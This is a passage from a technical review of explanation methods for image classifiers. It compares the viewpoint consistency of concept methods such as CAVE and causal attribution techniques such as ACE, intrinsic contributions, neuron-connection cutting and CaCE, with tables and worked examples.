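| CAVE | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.23 | 0.24 |
| ICE on NOVUM | 0.28 | 0.27 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| CRAFT on NOVUM | 0.28 | 0.26 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| TesNet | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.12 |
| Label-free bottleneck | 0.15 | 0.14 | 0.13 | 0.11 |

In the preprint, Pham and colleagues used a scale from 0 to 2 on which lower was better. CAVE scored 1.05 (0.47 on the new scale), ICE 1.25 (0.37), CRAFT 1.30 (0.35) and the label-free bottleneck 1.49 (0.26). On the new scale, all four scores fell between the versions, but CAVE kept its lead. The change from cuboids to ellipsoids doesn't explain the drop, because cuboids score 0.40 in the final paper when CAVE trains on labelled poses.

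The published formula also doesn't seem to match the published numbers. It scales each relevance map over the whole photograph, so relevance on the background is lost when the map is projected onto the CAD model. Two maps with half their relevance on the road would therefore score at least 0.5. In a related test, ICE places only 44% of its relevance on the object, which would imply a score of at least 0.56, but the published score is 0.28. Pham and colleagues probably rescaled the maps after projecting them.

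A more serious problem for the comparison is the step from concepts to pixels. Pham and colleagues tried several ways of tracing CAVE's own concepts on Pascal3D+:

| Tracing method | 3D consistency |
|---|---|
| Adapted relevance propagation | 0.40 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.35 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.32 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.31 |
| Standard relevance propagation | 0.29 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.27 |

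When Grad-CAM is used to trace its concepts, CAVE falls to the level of ICE, even though the concepts themselves haven't changed. The competing methods traced concepts in their own ways, so some of CAVE's lead may come from better tracing. The label-free bottleneck and TesNet also used images of 224 by 224 pixels, much smaller than CAVE's. Tracing every method's concepts by the same rule, where the architecture allows it, would make the comparison fairer.

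These figures don't provide the missing saliency baseline either, because they trace CAVE's concepts rather than an ordinary network's class score. Projecting a ResNet-50's Grad-CAM map for "car" onto the same CAD models could provide one. Without that comparison, the experiment shows that some concepts stay in place better than others, but not that concepts stay in place better than saliency maps.

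### Accuracy with hidden parts and unusual poses

Occlusion, like a change of viewpoint, hides parts of the object. In the preprint, CAVE correctly classified 96.9% of photographs with 20–40% occlusion, compared with 90.7% for PIP-Net, its best interpretable competitor, and 92.5% for a plain ResNet-50. CAVE's advantage over the ResNet-50 was therefore 4.4 percentage points. The final model reaches 94.8% because it trains on estimated poses instead of labelled ones.

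The next table compares CAVE with the label-free bottleneck in both versions. The occlusion columns average three levels, from 20–40% to 60–80%.

| Model | Occlusion, preprint | Occlusion, final | OOD-CV, preprint | OOD-CV, final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAVE, labelled poses | 79.4% | 81.3% | 81.4% | 84.0% |
| CAVE, estimated poses | – | 76.8% | – | 80.3% |
| Label-free bottleneck | 66.4% | 66.4% | 83.6% | 73.5% |

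The bottleneck scored higher than CAVE on OOD-CV in the preprint but much lower in the final version, and Pham and colleagues do not explain the reversal. The bottleneck's accuracy on ordinary and occluded photographs is the same in both versions, so the model has probably not changed. It may matter that, for the preprint, they ignored the scores of two classes that OOD-CV doesn't contain, a step the final paper doesn't mention. The newer figure looks more plausible, since the preprint put the bottleneck ten points above a plain ResNet-50, which scored 73.4%, and there is no obvious reason for a bottleneck to beat the same kind of network by that much.

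CAVE's lead over competitors under occlusion is also smaller than the roughly 10% stated in the final paper's text. MGProto, a prototype network, averages 73.8%, three points behind CAVE.

Unusual poses make up just 8% of OOD-CV, so it mainly tests other nuisances. CAVE is least accurate on unusual poses, at 72.8%, compared with 77.6% for weather and at least 81% for the rest. It correctly labels only 22% of buses and 32% of chairs in unusual poses, compared with 90% of trains. Pham and colleagues give no separate pose results for the other models, so CAVE's overall lead on OOD-CV doesn't show that it handles viewpoint better. Rendering one bus at chosen angles would be a cleaner test, because the researcher would directly set pose as a causal variable.

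CAVE's 3D consistency is about the same for unusual poses (0.227) as for the other four nuisances (0.234 to 0.239), a difference well within the variation between training runs. Under occlusion, consistency keeps falling up to the heaviest level. The overall average falls from 0.29 to 0.21 and then only to 0.20, but the last average excludes four classes because none of their concepts appear in at least half the photographs at that level. For the other eight, the average falls from about 0.25 to 0.17 in the last step.

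### Where the poses come from

NOVUM and the original CAVE need a labelled pose for every training image. The final version of CAVE gets its poses from Orient-Anything, a network that estimates an object's orientation from a single image. Its estimate of the horizontal angle is within 30 degrees of the true angle for 94% of the training images in Pascal3D+, but only 48% of those in ImageNet3D. When these estimates replace the labels, CAVE's accuracy on ImageNet3D falls from 88.5% to 84.6%, and its 3D consistency falls from 0.43 to 0.40.

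Symmetrical objects cause many of the errors. If Orient-Anything confuses the two ends of a boat, CAVE may learn a concept that responds at the wrong end. Pham and colleagues note that this needn't affect the predicted class, since both ends still match "boat" concepts. A user who saw only the concept list would miss two failures. One boat concept highlights only the stern in some photographs and both ends in others, and a "front wheel" concept for bicycles also highlights the back wheel when the perspective is extreme.

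The fixed ellipsoid suits a car or a sofa better than a person or a horse, whose parts move relative to one another. ImageNet3D extends the evidence from 12 classes to 189, but CAVE still assumes one shape for each class and, in most cases, a single object near the centre of the picture.

### Do image features survive a new viewpoint?

Most concept methods read their concepts from networks that never learned about pose. A concept vector can follow a headlight to a new view only if the activations for the headlight stay similar. El Banani, Raj and colleagues (2024), in *Probing the 3D Awareness of Visual Foundation Models*, tested this on large general-purpose image networks. They took two photographs of an object, matched each feature in the first to the most similar feature in the second, and kept the 1,000 most distinctive matches. They then measured how many matches joined points close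 together on the actual object. These are the percentages for three networks, by the difference in viewing angle:

| Network and layer | 0–30° | 30–60° | 60–90° | 90–120° |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, third of four layers tested | 94.4 | 68.8 | 36.8 | 20.5 |
| DINOv2, last layer | 90.6 | 69.3 | 45.9 | 32.0 |
| Stable Diffusion, second layer | 91.2 | 58.9 | 25.7 | 11.1 |
| CLIP, first layer | 42.3 | 26.2 | 16.2 | 10.7 |

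DINOv2 learns from images without labels, while Stable Diffusion generates images from text. Both match points between two views well when the camera barely moves and poorly when it moves a long way. Some of this decline is unavoidable, because a larger turn hides more of the surface and a hidden point has no correct match. But hidden points affect both networks, and Stable Diffusion's accuracy still falls far more than DINOv2's.

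DINOv2's third layer is slightly better for small turns and its last layer is clearly better for large ones, so a researcher who tests only small turns could read concepts from the wrong layer. CLIP matches individual points poorly even at small angles, but label-free bottlenecks use only CLIP's vector for the whole image, so this does not prove that their concept lists are unstable.

When the viewpoint changes by a large angle, Stable Diffusion confuses one chair leg with another, or an aeroplane's left stabiliser with its right one, but rarely confuses a leg with a seat. El Banani and colleagues conclude that the features capture what a part is better than where it belongs on the object. Concepts from such features would probably still identify a wheel but fail to distinguish one wheel from another.

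Newer networks have improved on this, though the progress at large angles comes mainly from training on several views. *DINOv3* (2025) reports 64.4% correct matches on the same collection of objects, 4.3 points more than DINOv2, but this figure combines small and large turns. In *Multi-View Foundation Models* (2025), the errors of all existing methods tested grow steadily with the viewing angle, while those of a network that processes several views together stay low. *DINOcular* (2026) finds that training on multiple views helps most when the viewpoint changes a lot. An ordinary classifier trained on single photographs doesn't get this benefit.

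A network can match points across views without accurately encoding an object's shape. *How Much 3D Do Video Foundation Models Encode?* (2025) found that DINOv2 does this matching very well but does much worse when a small added network has to recover three-dimensional structure from its features. This is a limitation for building 3D models, but a concept explanation only needs the feature for "headlight" to stay on the headlight as the viewpoint changes.

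A tiny change of viewpoint can sometimes change the features a lot. In *Not all Views are Created Equal*, Michalkiewicz, Bai and colleagues (2024) studied household objects rendered at five-degree steps and videos of real objects. They call a view unstable if its features differ strongly from those of neighbouring views, and set the threshold so that about 3% of views qualify. Some unstable views are "accidental", meaning that the camera angle hides the object's structure, as when a painting is seen exactly edge-on. Others are rare in the training data.

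CLIP's top five predictions included the correct category for 69% of stable views of the rendered objects, 43% of rare ones and 3% of accidental ones. An explanation of the edge-on painting should differ from one for the front view, since almost nothing that identifies a painting is visible. For a rare view that shows all the usual parts, a large change in the explanation is harder to justify. The sets of accidental views overlapped moderately across the study's nine networks, with an average Jaccard overlap of 0.52, but the sets of other unstable views hardly overlapped (0.12). The rare views that disturb an explanation therefore depend on the network. Michalkiewicz and colleagues recognised unstable views from the features alone, with 82% to 97% accuracy on the rendered objects and 72% to 77% on the videos. A program could use this check to warn that the explanation for a particular angle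 may be unreliable.

### Matching concept maps across views

*ConceptPose* (Kuang, Velikova and colleagues, 2025) provides indirect evidence that concepts can stay attached to object parts. The method estimates how an object has turned between two photographs. For a mug, a language model lists concepts such as "handle", "rim" and "base". SigLIP2, a network trained on images and texts, scores how well the photograph fits each concept, and Grad-CAM turns each score into a map. A depth camera gives each pixel's position in space, so each point on the mug's visible surface gets a list of concept values. The program pairs points from the two photographs that have similar lists, then looks for one rotation and shift that aligns many of the pairs.

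A pose counts as correct if points on the object end up, on average, within a tenth of its diameter of their true positions. On REAL275, a collection of household objects, the method got 71.5% of poses right, compared with 53.5% for the best earlier method. It also led on the three other collections by this measure, without any training on the task. The photographs in most pairs came from different scenes, so backgrounds often changed along with the viewpoint. The method could hardly have worked so well if the map for "handle" had landed on different parts of the mug in different photographs.

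The program can tolerate many wrong pairs, however. To find the pose, it repeatedly picks a few pairs at random and keeps the rotation and shift that fit the most pairs. If only one pair in ten were right, three random pairs would all be right about once in a thousand attempts, so 100,000 attempts would still include about 100 fully correct sets. A final step aligns the two surfaces by shape alone. A correct pose therefore shows only that some concept values, not necessarily most, stayed in place.

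The number of concepts matters less than one might expect, since three per object still gave 64.3%. But when Kuang and colleagues reduced each map to "present" or "absent" at every point, the result fell from 71.5% to 30.5%. The graded concept values must therefore add a good deal of information to the depth data, and reducing them to yes or no discards much of it.

Results on the choice of network are again mixed. *Evaluating Foundation Models' 3D Understanding Through Multi-View Correspondence Analysis* (2025) found that DINOv3 was best at recognising object parts from new angles and that SigLIP2 was much worse. In ConceptPose, SigLIP2 scored 72.0%, compared with 62.3% for DINOv3 and 54.1% for CLIP. That comparison is uneven, because DINOv3 received smaller images and its maps came from comparing image patches directly with text instead of from Grad-CAM. Still, a test of raw features isn't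 enough to tell how steady the concept maps built on them will be.

These maps also explain how well an image fits a phrase, not why a classifier chose "mug". The method needs depth data and an outline of the object, which an ordinary photograph doesn't provide. Kuang and colleagues don't break their results down by viewing angle, but note that performance drops for highly asymmetric objects under extreme viewpoint changes.

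## Causal attribution to pixels and neurons

A map can locate a mug's handle without showing whether the classifier needs the handle to output "mug". The most direct way to find out is to change something and see how the class score responds. Changing a real scene takes effort, but a program can set any number inside a trained network to any value and run the rest as usual. Several methods use this to measure the causal effects of single pixels and neurons.

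### A network as a causal model

A structural causal model is a set of variables, each with an equation that computes it from its causes. The intervention do(x = a) replaces the equation for x with x = a and leaves the other equations unchanged.

A trained network already has this form, because it computes each neuron from earlier ones. For example, a tiny network might have two pixels, x₁ and x₂, a hidden neuron h = max(0, x₁ − x₂) and the score s = 2h + x₂. For the pixels (0.9, 0.4), h is 0.5 and the score is 1.4. Setting h to 0 gives a score of 0.4, so the neuron's activity adds 1.0 to the score. Setting x₂ to 0 instead raises h to 0.9 and the score to 1.8.

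We know every equation in a trained network, so we can compute the exact effect of any one intervention on any one image. In medicine or economics, researchers have to infer such equations from data and may mistake correlation for cause. For a network, the difficult choices are which values to set and how to summarise the effects over many images.

Gradients are also causal effects in this sense. Chattopadhyay and colleagues note that a gradient measures the effect of a tiny intervention on one pixel while the others stay fixed. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) interprets Integrated Gradients as an average of such effects along the path from the baseline, and adds that these values leave out part of the causal structure. Intervening therefore doesn't by itself make an explanation steady, because the unsteady methods also intervene.

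### The average causal effect

Chattopadhyay and colleagues define the average causal effect of setting pixel xᵢ to the value α as

ACE(xᵢ = α) = E[y | do(xᵢ = α)] − reference,

where y is the class score and E is the average over the values that the other pixels take in the data. To compute the first term directly, one would set the pixel to α in thousands of photographs and average the scores. The reference is the same average taken once more over all values in the pixel's range, each equally likely. A positive result means that α raises the score more than a typical value would. A user with a reason to prefer a particular reference value can use that instead.

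This definition assumes that pixels don't cause one another. Neighbouring pixels are correlated because the same object and light produce them, but painting one pixel white doesn't change the others, so they keep their usual distribution. Where one input does cause another, *Towards Learning and Explaining Indirect Causal Effects in Neural Networks* (2023) splits the total effect into a direct part and an indirect part that passes through the other inputs.

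The direct computation is far too slow for photographs. Ten settings for each of 150,528 pixel values, averaged over 10,000 photographs, would take 15 billion runs of the network. Chattopadhyay and colleagues therefore approximate the average by

E[y | do(xᵢ = α)] ≈ f(μ) + ½ Σ HⱼₖCⱼₖ, summed over all pairs of pixels j and k.

Here f is the network, μ is the average image with pixel i set to α, and H contains the second derivatives of f at μ. C is the covariance matrix of the pixels, with zeros in the row and column for pixel i because its value is fixed. The first-derivative terms vanish because deviations from the mean average to zero. A numerical shortcut for the sum reduced the time for one computation from 3.04 to 0.04 seconds on a network trained on handwritten digits. A polynomial fitted through the results for several values of α lets a user look up the effect of any other value.

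The approximation suits smooth functions, but many image classifiers use ReLU units, whose second derivatives are zero except where a unit switches on or off. For the class score of a ReLU network, the sum is therefore zero, leaving only f(μ). For a single unit max(0, x), with x equally likely to be 1 or −1, the true average is 0.5, but the approximation gives 0. In a photograph classifier, μ is a grey blur unlike any of the photographs, and the "average effect" becomes one pixel's effect on the score for that blur. Chattopadhyay and colleagues assume smooth units, though they used ReLU units in an experiment on flower measurements.

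Their test on images explained a generator rather than a classifier. They trained the generator to draw handwritten digits from a digit label and ten other numbers, then measured how each of these inputs affected every pixel. Choosing a digit raised the values of the pixels where that digit appears, and two of the numbers seemed to control the rotation and size of an "8". These results agree with how the generator works, but the experiment did not test whether explanations stay the same when images are altered.

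### What averaging absorbs and what it hides

Let f = x₁x₂, where x₂ is zero on average. The gradient for x₁ equals x₂, so it flips whenever x₂ changes sign. At (3, 0.1) it is 0.1, and after a slight disturbance that takes x₂ to −0.1, it is −0.1. The average causal effect of x₁ is always 0, because

E[f | do(x₁ = α)] = α · E[x₂] = 0

for every α, so the reference is 0 as well.

Noise in the image cannot change this score, even though x₁ affects the output. When x₂ is 5, raising x₁ by one adds 5 to the output, and when x₂ is −5, it subtracts 5. These opposite effects cancel, which keeps the average stable but hides the influence of x₁. Reporting the average size of the effect alongside its signed average would reveal this influence. For example, if x₂ is always 1 or −1, raising x₁ by one moves the output up or down by 1, so the average size of the effect is 1.

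Because the average causal effect of a pixel averages over the other pixels, it depends only on that pixel's own value. Noise elsewhere in the photograph therefore doesn't affect it, but noise or a lighting change at the pixel itself does. For a score that is a weighted sum, the average causal effect is the pixel's weight times its value's distance from the middle of its range, which is the same as Integrated Gradients with a mid-grey baseline. Brightening a photograph can therefore change the ranking of its pixels here too.

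A more serious difficulty with photographs is that a pixel's average effect doesn't take account of what surrounds the pixel. Suppose a classifier gives the same score wherever the car stands, and cars are equally likely to stand anywhere. Every pixel then has the same curve relating its value to its average effect, so two equally bright pixels of the same colour get the same attribution score, even if one lies on a headlight and the other on a white wall. A map of such effects is little more than a recoloured copy of the photograph. In real collections, objects tend to be near the centre, so the curves differ somewhat by position, but they still ignore the surrounding pixels.

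### Intrinsic contributions

*On Measuring Intrinsic Causal Attributions in Deep Neural Networks* (Saha, Rathore and colleagues, 2025) measures how much each input adds to the variation in a network's output. Its example is a relay race in which runner A hands over the baton late and runner B loses more time. B's intrinsic contribution to the team's delay is only the extra time B lost.

To separate the two, they write each input as a function of its causes and its own independent noise variable. Let φ(I) = Var(E[y | U_I]) / Var(y) be the share of the output's variance that the noise variables in a set I account for. The intrinsic contribution of input j given I is φ(I ∪ {j}) − φ(I). Because this depends on I, they average it over all orders of the inputs in which causes come before their effects, or over all possible orders.

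This recovers the influence that the average causal effect missed. For x₁x₂, with independent inputs that are both zero on average, knowing either input alone doesn't change the expected output, so φ is 0. The two inputs together determine the output, so φ is 1 when both are known. Whichever input comes second gets all the credit, and averaging over the two orders gives each input one half.

However, the credit has no sign and describes a whole collection of images, so it can't explain why one photograph was classified as a "car". It can also go to an input that the network doesn't use. Suppose x₂ equals x₁ plus independent noise with the same variance as x₁, and the network outputs x₂. Half the variance in x₂ comes from x₁, so x₁ receives half the credit. This is sensible for tracing where the variation comes from, but not for identifying which inputs the network uses.

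A noisier camera can change the contributions as well. If the output is x₁ + x₂ and the two inputs are independent with equal variance, each contributes half of the output's variance. If sensor noise doubles the variance of x₂ alone, the shares become one third and two thirds, although the network is the same.

The method needs a causal graph of the inputs with no hidden common causes. Pixels don't meet this condition because their values share causes, such as the lamp and the car, that are not among the inputs. Saha and colleagues tested the method only on three tables, one synthetic, one on cars' fuel consumption and one on criminal records. When they set to zero the inputs that the method ranked as unimportant, the fuel predictions changed slightly less than when they used the ranking from LIME, the best alternative (2.52 against 2.72 on their scale). This is modest evidence of faithfulness,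 and they didn't test stability.

### Cutting connections between neurons

In *Causal Analysis for Robust Interpretability of Neural Networks* (2024), Ahmad, Béreux and colleagues intervene on the connections between neurons. They did test stability on images. For one class, their method works as follows:

1. Take a unit in the last hidden layer, where a unit is a neuron or a convolutional channel. Set its connection to the class score to zero.
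2. Run images of that class through the network and record how much the score changes for each one.
3. Use a t-test at the 5% level to check whether the average change differs from zero. If cutting the connection lowers the score, the unit is "critical". If it raises the score, the unit is "harmful".
4. Move one layer back and repeat the test, cutting each unit's connections to the critical units already found.

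The critical units and their connections form a graph for the class. For the digit 3 in LeNet, a small network, the graph includes 3 of the 6 channels in the first layer and 13 of the 84 units in the last hidden layer. According to the supplement by Ahmad and colleagues, processing one class takes 23 seconds for this network and almost three hours for ResNet50V2.

To explain an image, the method runs it through the network and takes the critical units in the last convolutional layer. For each unit, it averages the filtered signals from the unit's critical parents, then combines the results into a map. This step uses no gradients.

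They first checked whether the graph depends on how strongly they intervene. Instead of cutting connections completely, they multiplied the weights by factors between 0.01 and 0.5. Across 1,000 runs, 98% to 100% of the units that appeared in any graph appeared in all of them. This result is guaranteed for the last hidden layer, because halving a connection's weight halves its effect on every image, and a t-test gives the same result when all effects shrink by the same factor. The images stayed the same, so this experiment doesn't test the effect of noise, lighting or viewpoint.

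The second test added white noise to ten copies of each image and measured the local Lipschitz estimate, which is the change in the explanation divided by the change in the image. The noise had a mean of 0.1 and a spread of 0.1, so it also brightened the images slightly. The tests covered LeNet on digits, ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 and four networks on ten ImageNet classes. The ImageNet comparison included plain gradients, gradient × input, Integrated Gradients, GradientSHAP, Deconvolution, Guided Backpropagation, excitation backpropagation and RISE, which masks random parts of the image. The two smaller tests included Occlusion.

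Ahmad and colleagues report that their explanations were the most stable in every experiment, by a clear margin, but they published the scores only as bars on a logarithmic scale, without exact values. On ImageNet, their maps were about as faithful as the others, judged by how fast the class probability fell when they replaced the most important regions with their mean colour. Disabling fewer than 20% of the critical units sharply reduced accuracy for the class, which shows that these units matter to the classifier. Even disabling half of them removed at most 3.8% of the network's neurons on average.

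### Where the stability comes from

The gain could come from intervening, from averaging over images or from discarding units, and the experiments don't separate these. Intervening is the least likely source. When the class score is a weighted sum of the last layer's units, cutting a connection removes the unit's activation times its weight from the score. Multiplying the gradient by the activation gives the same number without intervening.

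Averaging probably matters more. Ahmad and colleagues build each graph from a separate set of images, then reuse it for both the clean test images and their noisy copies. Noise in a test image can therefore change only the units' activations, not which units count, and those activations are on a coarse grid where much of the noise has cancelled out. MACE's fixed weights offer the same protection, as would a random selection of channels fixed in advance, though the random selection's maps would be less faithful.

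Discarding units may help if the discarded ones are noisier, as Ahmad and colleagues suggest, but the t-test selects for consistency more than strength. With 100 images, a unit can pass even if its average effect is only a fifth of the standard deviation. A unit that raises the score by 5 for half the images and lowers it by 5 for the other half fails because its average effect is zero, like that of x₁ in the product example.

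The comparison also leaves out Grad-CAM, an obvious competitor whose maps are coarse and fairly steady. The scale of the maps may account for part of the lead. Ahmad and colleagues say they normalise their maps to act like probabilities. If each map summed to 1 in the stability test, two maps could never be more than √2 apart. The noise moves a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels by about 55 (taking the spread as a standard deviation), so the score could not exceed 0.026 even if the highlight jumped from one corner to the other. The axis for the ImageNet results runs from 0.0001 to 1,000, which suggests differences in scale as well as in steadiness.

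Three extra runs would settle most of this: one with the same number of randomly chosen units, one with units chosen by gradient × activation, and one with the graph recomputed from noisy images. All the maps should have the same length before scoring.

### The objection from unnatural images

Setting pixels one at a time produces images that no camera would produce, such as a black tyre with a single white dot. A network learns only from natural photographs, so nothing in its training determines how it should respond to them. Changing one pixel rarely changes the network's output, so many methods mask whole regions, which makes the images even less like natural photographs.

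Some causal methods look for a smallest set of pixels that keeps the label when everything else is masked. Kelly and Chockler (2025), in *Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification*, derive these sets from the theory of actual causes, which deals with the causes of one particular outcome rather than an average over many. The sets their program finds cover about 4% of the image on average. But in a photograph of a ladybird, revealing ten or twenty more pixels (the paper gives both numbers) changed the label to a young newt. A smallest set is fragile by definition, because removing any of its pixels changes the label.

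The mask itself can also affect the network's output. *Activation-Deactivation* (Chanchal, Kelly and Chockler, 2025) shows sets of pixels that a network labels "ibex" although they contain no part of the animal. For the same photograph and network, these sets change with the colour of the mask.

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, argue that when a method leaves out a feature, it should average over that feature's overall distribution, ignoring its correlation with the remaining features, even if this produces unnatural images. Suppose x₂ is always a copy of x₁, and the network uses only x₁. Averaging that preserves the correlation assigns relevance to x₂ because it predicts the output, whereas intervening on x₂ correctly shows that it has no effect. Isolating the effect of x₂ requires inputs in which x₁ and x₂ differ, which never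 occur in the data.

Strobel, Azeem and Leue (2026), in *Computing Actual Causes for Neural Network Predictions under Structured Causal Inputs*, take the opposite view and include the dependencies between inputs in the causal model. In their case study, 14.9% of the causes found without these dependencies were spurious under that model. The two groups disagree partly because Janzing and colleagues describe the network's function on its own, while Strobel and colleagues describe the network together with the world that supplies its inputs. The second approach is not yet feasible for photographs, since the largest models in the paper have 28 variables.

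Another approach is to fill the masked region with realistic content. *Photorealistic Inpainting for Perturbation-based Explanations in Ecological Monitoring* (2025) favours image generators for this because blurring and masking tend to produce implausible pictures. But generators have trouble filling in scattered single pixels, so *A Meaningful Perturbation Metric for Evaluating Explainability Methods* (2025) uses patches 16 pixels wide. It also replaces at most half the image, since beyond that the generator often adds a new object. The measured effect is then that of a whole patch, and it depends on what the generator puts there. *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (2026) notes that such replacements can introduce artifacts. It also discusses retraining the classifier on masked images, which takes a lot of computation and requires access to the model. The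 resulting explanation also applies to a slightly different classifier.

Chanchal and colleagues leave the pixels unchanged and instead set the activations that depend on the masked region to zero, layer by layer. If nothing is masked, the network's output is unchanged. Near the edge of a mask, some activations combine visible and masked pixels, so a little information about the masked region leaks through. The current version works only for convolutional networks. Later layers also receive blocks of zeros that may not have occurred in training, so the objection about unfamiliar inputs may still apply inside the network.

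They tested each set of pixels by pasting it onto 100 plain backgrounds and 100 photographs of other classes, and counting how often the classifier kept the original label. Their sets usually did better than those found with masks. But on the photographs, the classifier kept the label only about 20% of the time, even for sets that had kept 90% of the original confidence on their own. A cut-out pasted onto another photograph is hardly a natural image either, so this test has the same weakness that the method was designed to avoid.

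### Which nuisances the studies covered

*Compositional Explanations for Image Classifiers* (Chockler, Kroening and Sun, 2021) presents an older method built for partly hidden objects. The method found these objects more accurately than existing tools and performed comparably when nothing was hidden. The table lists the image changes each study tested.

| Study | What gets the credit | Changes tested |
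|---|---|---|
| Chattopadhyay and colleagues | single inputs | none |
| Saha and colleagues | columns of a table | none |
| Ahmad and colleagues | neurons, then image regions | white noise with slight brightening |
| Chockler and colleagues | sets of pixels | partly hidden objects |
| Chanchal and colleagues | sets of pixels | new backgrounds |
| Kelly and Chockler | sets of pixels | none, but a proof for a constant shift |

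Kelly and Chockler's proof, like Chattopadhyay and colleagues' argument about shifted inputs, does not cover the case where a single network receives a brighter photograph.

No study of causal attribution to pixels or neurons appears to have tested a real change in lighting or pose. The closest experiment tested ordinary attribution methods. *Feature salience* (2026) darkened and brightened photographs of animals and vehicles and measured how much importance each method assigned to the lightness channel. For every method except Deconvolution, that importance fell when images were darker and rose when they were brighter.

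The graphs of Ahmad and colleagues would be a good starting point because they might still work when the viewpoint changes. Suppose cutting a "headlight" unit lowers the "car" score by 1 in front views and has no effect in rear views. With 50 images of each, the average effect is 0.5 and the t-value is about 10, so the graph keeps the unit. In a rear view, the unit should then be nearly inactive, and the map would highlight the parts still visible. Computing separate graphs from front and rear views and comparing their critical units would show whether real networks behave this way.

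## Causal effects of concepts, with lighting and pose as variables

A photograph contains no single number for "headlight" that a researcher could set to zero, as one can with a neuron. To measure how a headlight affects the classifier's output, the researcher has to change it in the process that produced the photograph. That process also includes the lighting, the camera and the car's position, so the same experiment can show whether these nuisance variables alter the headlight's effect.

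### From the scene to the score

Goyal and colleagues describe this process with a causal graph, in which arrows run from causes to effects. Arrows run to the image from the objects, background, lighting, camera angle and camera properties, and from the image to the classifier's output. Lighting can therefore affect the output only by changing the image. The arrow from the image to the output represents the network, and the others represent physical processes that we know only in part.

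In symbols, the concepts C₀, …, Cₖ and some random variation ε produce the image I = g(C₀, …, Cₖ, ε), and the classifier computes f(I). For a concept C₀ that is either present (1) or absent (0), the causal concept effect is

CaCE(C₀) = E[f(I) | do(C₀ = 1)] − E[f(I) | do(C₀ = 0)].

A concept's causal effect on a classifier is the average difference in score between versions of each scene with and without the concept, with everything else kept the same. This definition fails for concepts that can't vary separately, such as "night" and "daylight", because adding night to a scene removes the daylight.

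The observed difference, E[f(I) | C₀ = 1] − E[f(I) | C₀ = 0], looks similar but compares photographs that happen to contain the concept with other photographs that don't. Suppose a classifier gives a class a score of 0.9 in bright images and 0.3 in dark ones, and snow makes no difference to it. People often photograph snow on sunny days, so 80% of the snow images are bright, compared with 30% of the others. The average scores are

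- with snow: 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.78
- without snow: 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.48

The observed difference is 0.30, but the causal effect is 0, because adding snow without changing the lighting doesn't change any score. Lighting is a confounder because it is correlated with snow and also affects the score.

If someone has recorded the lighting, ordinary photographs are enough to estimate the effect of snow correctly. Among the bright images, those with and without snow both average 0.9, and among the dark ones both average 0.3. Adjusting for recorded variables in this way works only if they include every confounder. Goyal and colleagues doubt that anyone can list all the confounders for natural images, so they change the images instead.

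### Effects that depend on the light

Even after confounding is removed, a concept's average causal effect can depend on the mix of imaging conditions. Suppose another concept raises the score by 0.4 in bright images and has no effect in dark ones. Its average causal effect is 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.20 if half the images are bright, but 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08 if only a fifth are. Both numbers are correct for the same network. They differ because the concept interacts with the lighting, and the average depends on how often each kind of lighting occurs.

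Reporting the effect separately for each condition solves this. The explanation then gives 0.4 for bright images and 0 for dark ones, and anyone with a different mix can work out their own average. For a condition L, such as lighting, noise level or camera angle, the effect is

CaCE(C₀ | L = l) = E[f(I) | do(C₀ = 1, L = l)] − E[f(I) | do(C₀ = 0, L = l)].

Suppose the car scores 0.9 with its headlights and 0.5 without them at noon, and 0.7 and 0.3 at dusk. Dusk lowers both scores, but the headlights add 0.4 each time, so their effect is stable. If the scores at dusk were 0.7 and 0.6, the headlights would add only 0.1, and the classifier would be relying on them less. The drawback is the number of conditions, since three kinds of lighting, eight angles and five noise levels already make 120.

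### Bars, bathrooms and faces

Goyal and colleagues first tested their measure on images they could change exactly. In the simplest set, each image shows one bar, the class is its orientation, and the concept is its colour. They found the true effect of colour by repainting each bar and recording the change in the classifier's score. In another set, they pasted an object, such as a dog, into photographs of bathrooms and showers, always at the same size and in the same place. They chose these two easily confused classes because the classifiers did not use the object when the classes were easier to tell apart.

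They also estimated the effect with a variational autoencoder, a network that learns to compress an image into a short code and redraw it from that code. Theirs also used the class and concept labels to redraw the image. For generated pairs, they picked a random code and generated two images from it, one with the concept and one without. For edited photographs, they compressed a real image, redrew it with the concept reversed, and compared the classifier's scores for the original and redrawn images.

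The percentages in the table show how often red bars, or pictures with the object, occur in each of the two classes.

| Images | True effect | Generated pairs | Edited photographs | Observed difference | TCAV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bars, 60% and 40% | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.21 | 0.76 |
| Bars, 99% and 1% | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.30 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Bars, 99% and 50% | 0.39 | 0.44 | 0.04 | 0.69 | 0.96 |
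| Rooms, 60% and 40% | 0.13 | 0.15 | 0.08 | 0.23 | 0.72 |
| Rooms, 99% and 1% | 0.69 | 0.65 | 0.35 | 0.84 | 1.00 |
| Rooms, 99% and 50% | 0.33 | 0.31 | 0.29 | 0.49 | 0.94 |

The 0.21 in the first row does not come from the classifier's use of colour. With classes of equal size, 60% of the red bars and 40% of the green bars are horizontal, so a perfect classifier that ignored colour would produce a difference of 0.20.

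TCAV scores are harder to compare with causal effects, because they measure how often a concept's influence is positive, regardless of its size. A score of 1.00 and a causal effect of 0.58 can therefore both be correct. In these six rows, TCAV scores rank the cases in each set correctly, but so does the observed difference, because the true effect rises with the correlation. In a further test, red appeared on 90% of the horizontal bars and 10% of the vertical ones. With enough training data, the classifier learned to ignore colour, so the true effect was zero. The TCAV score was still 1.0, which would mislead anyone who read it as a measure of importance.

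Generated pairs consistently give estimates close to the true effect, while edited photographs often give about half of it or less. The true effect is unknown for the celebrity portraits, where the concept was blonde hair. Edited photographs gave an estimate of 0.513 there, close to the 0.523 from StarGAN, another image generator, but two generators trained on the same faces may make the same mistakes.

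### How the generator's errors enter the explanation

An image generator learns from photographs in which concepts occur together, so its edits can reintroduce the confounding. In the snow example, suppose half the images are dark, and the generator also brightens 40% of these when it adds snow. The score then rises by 0.6 in a fifth of all images, so snow appears to have an average effect of 0.12, although the classifier still ignores snow. An incomplete edit usually makes the measured effect too small, as would probably happen if the generator left half the headlight visible when removing it.

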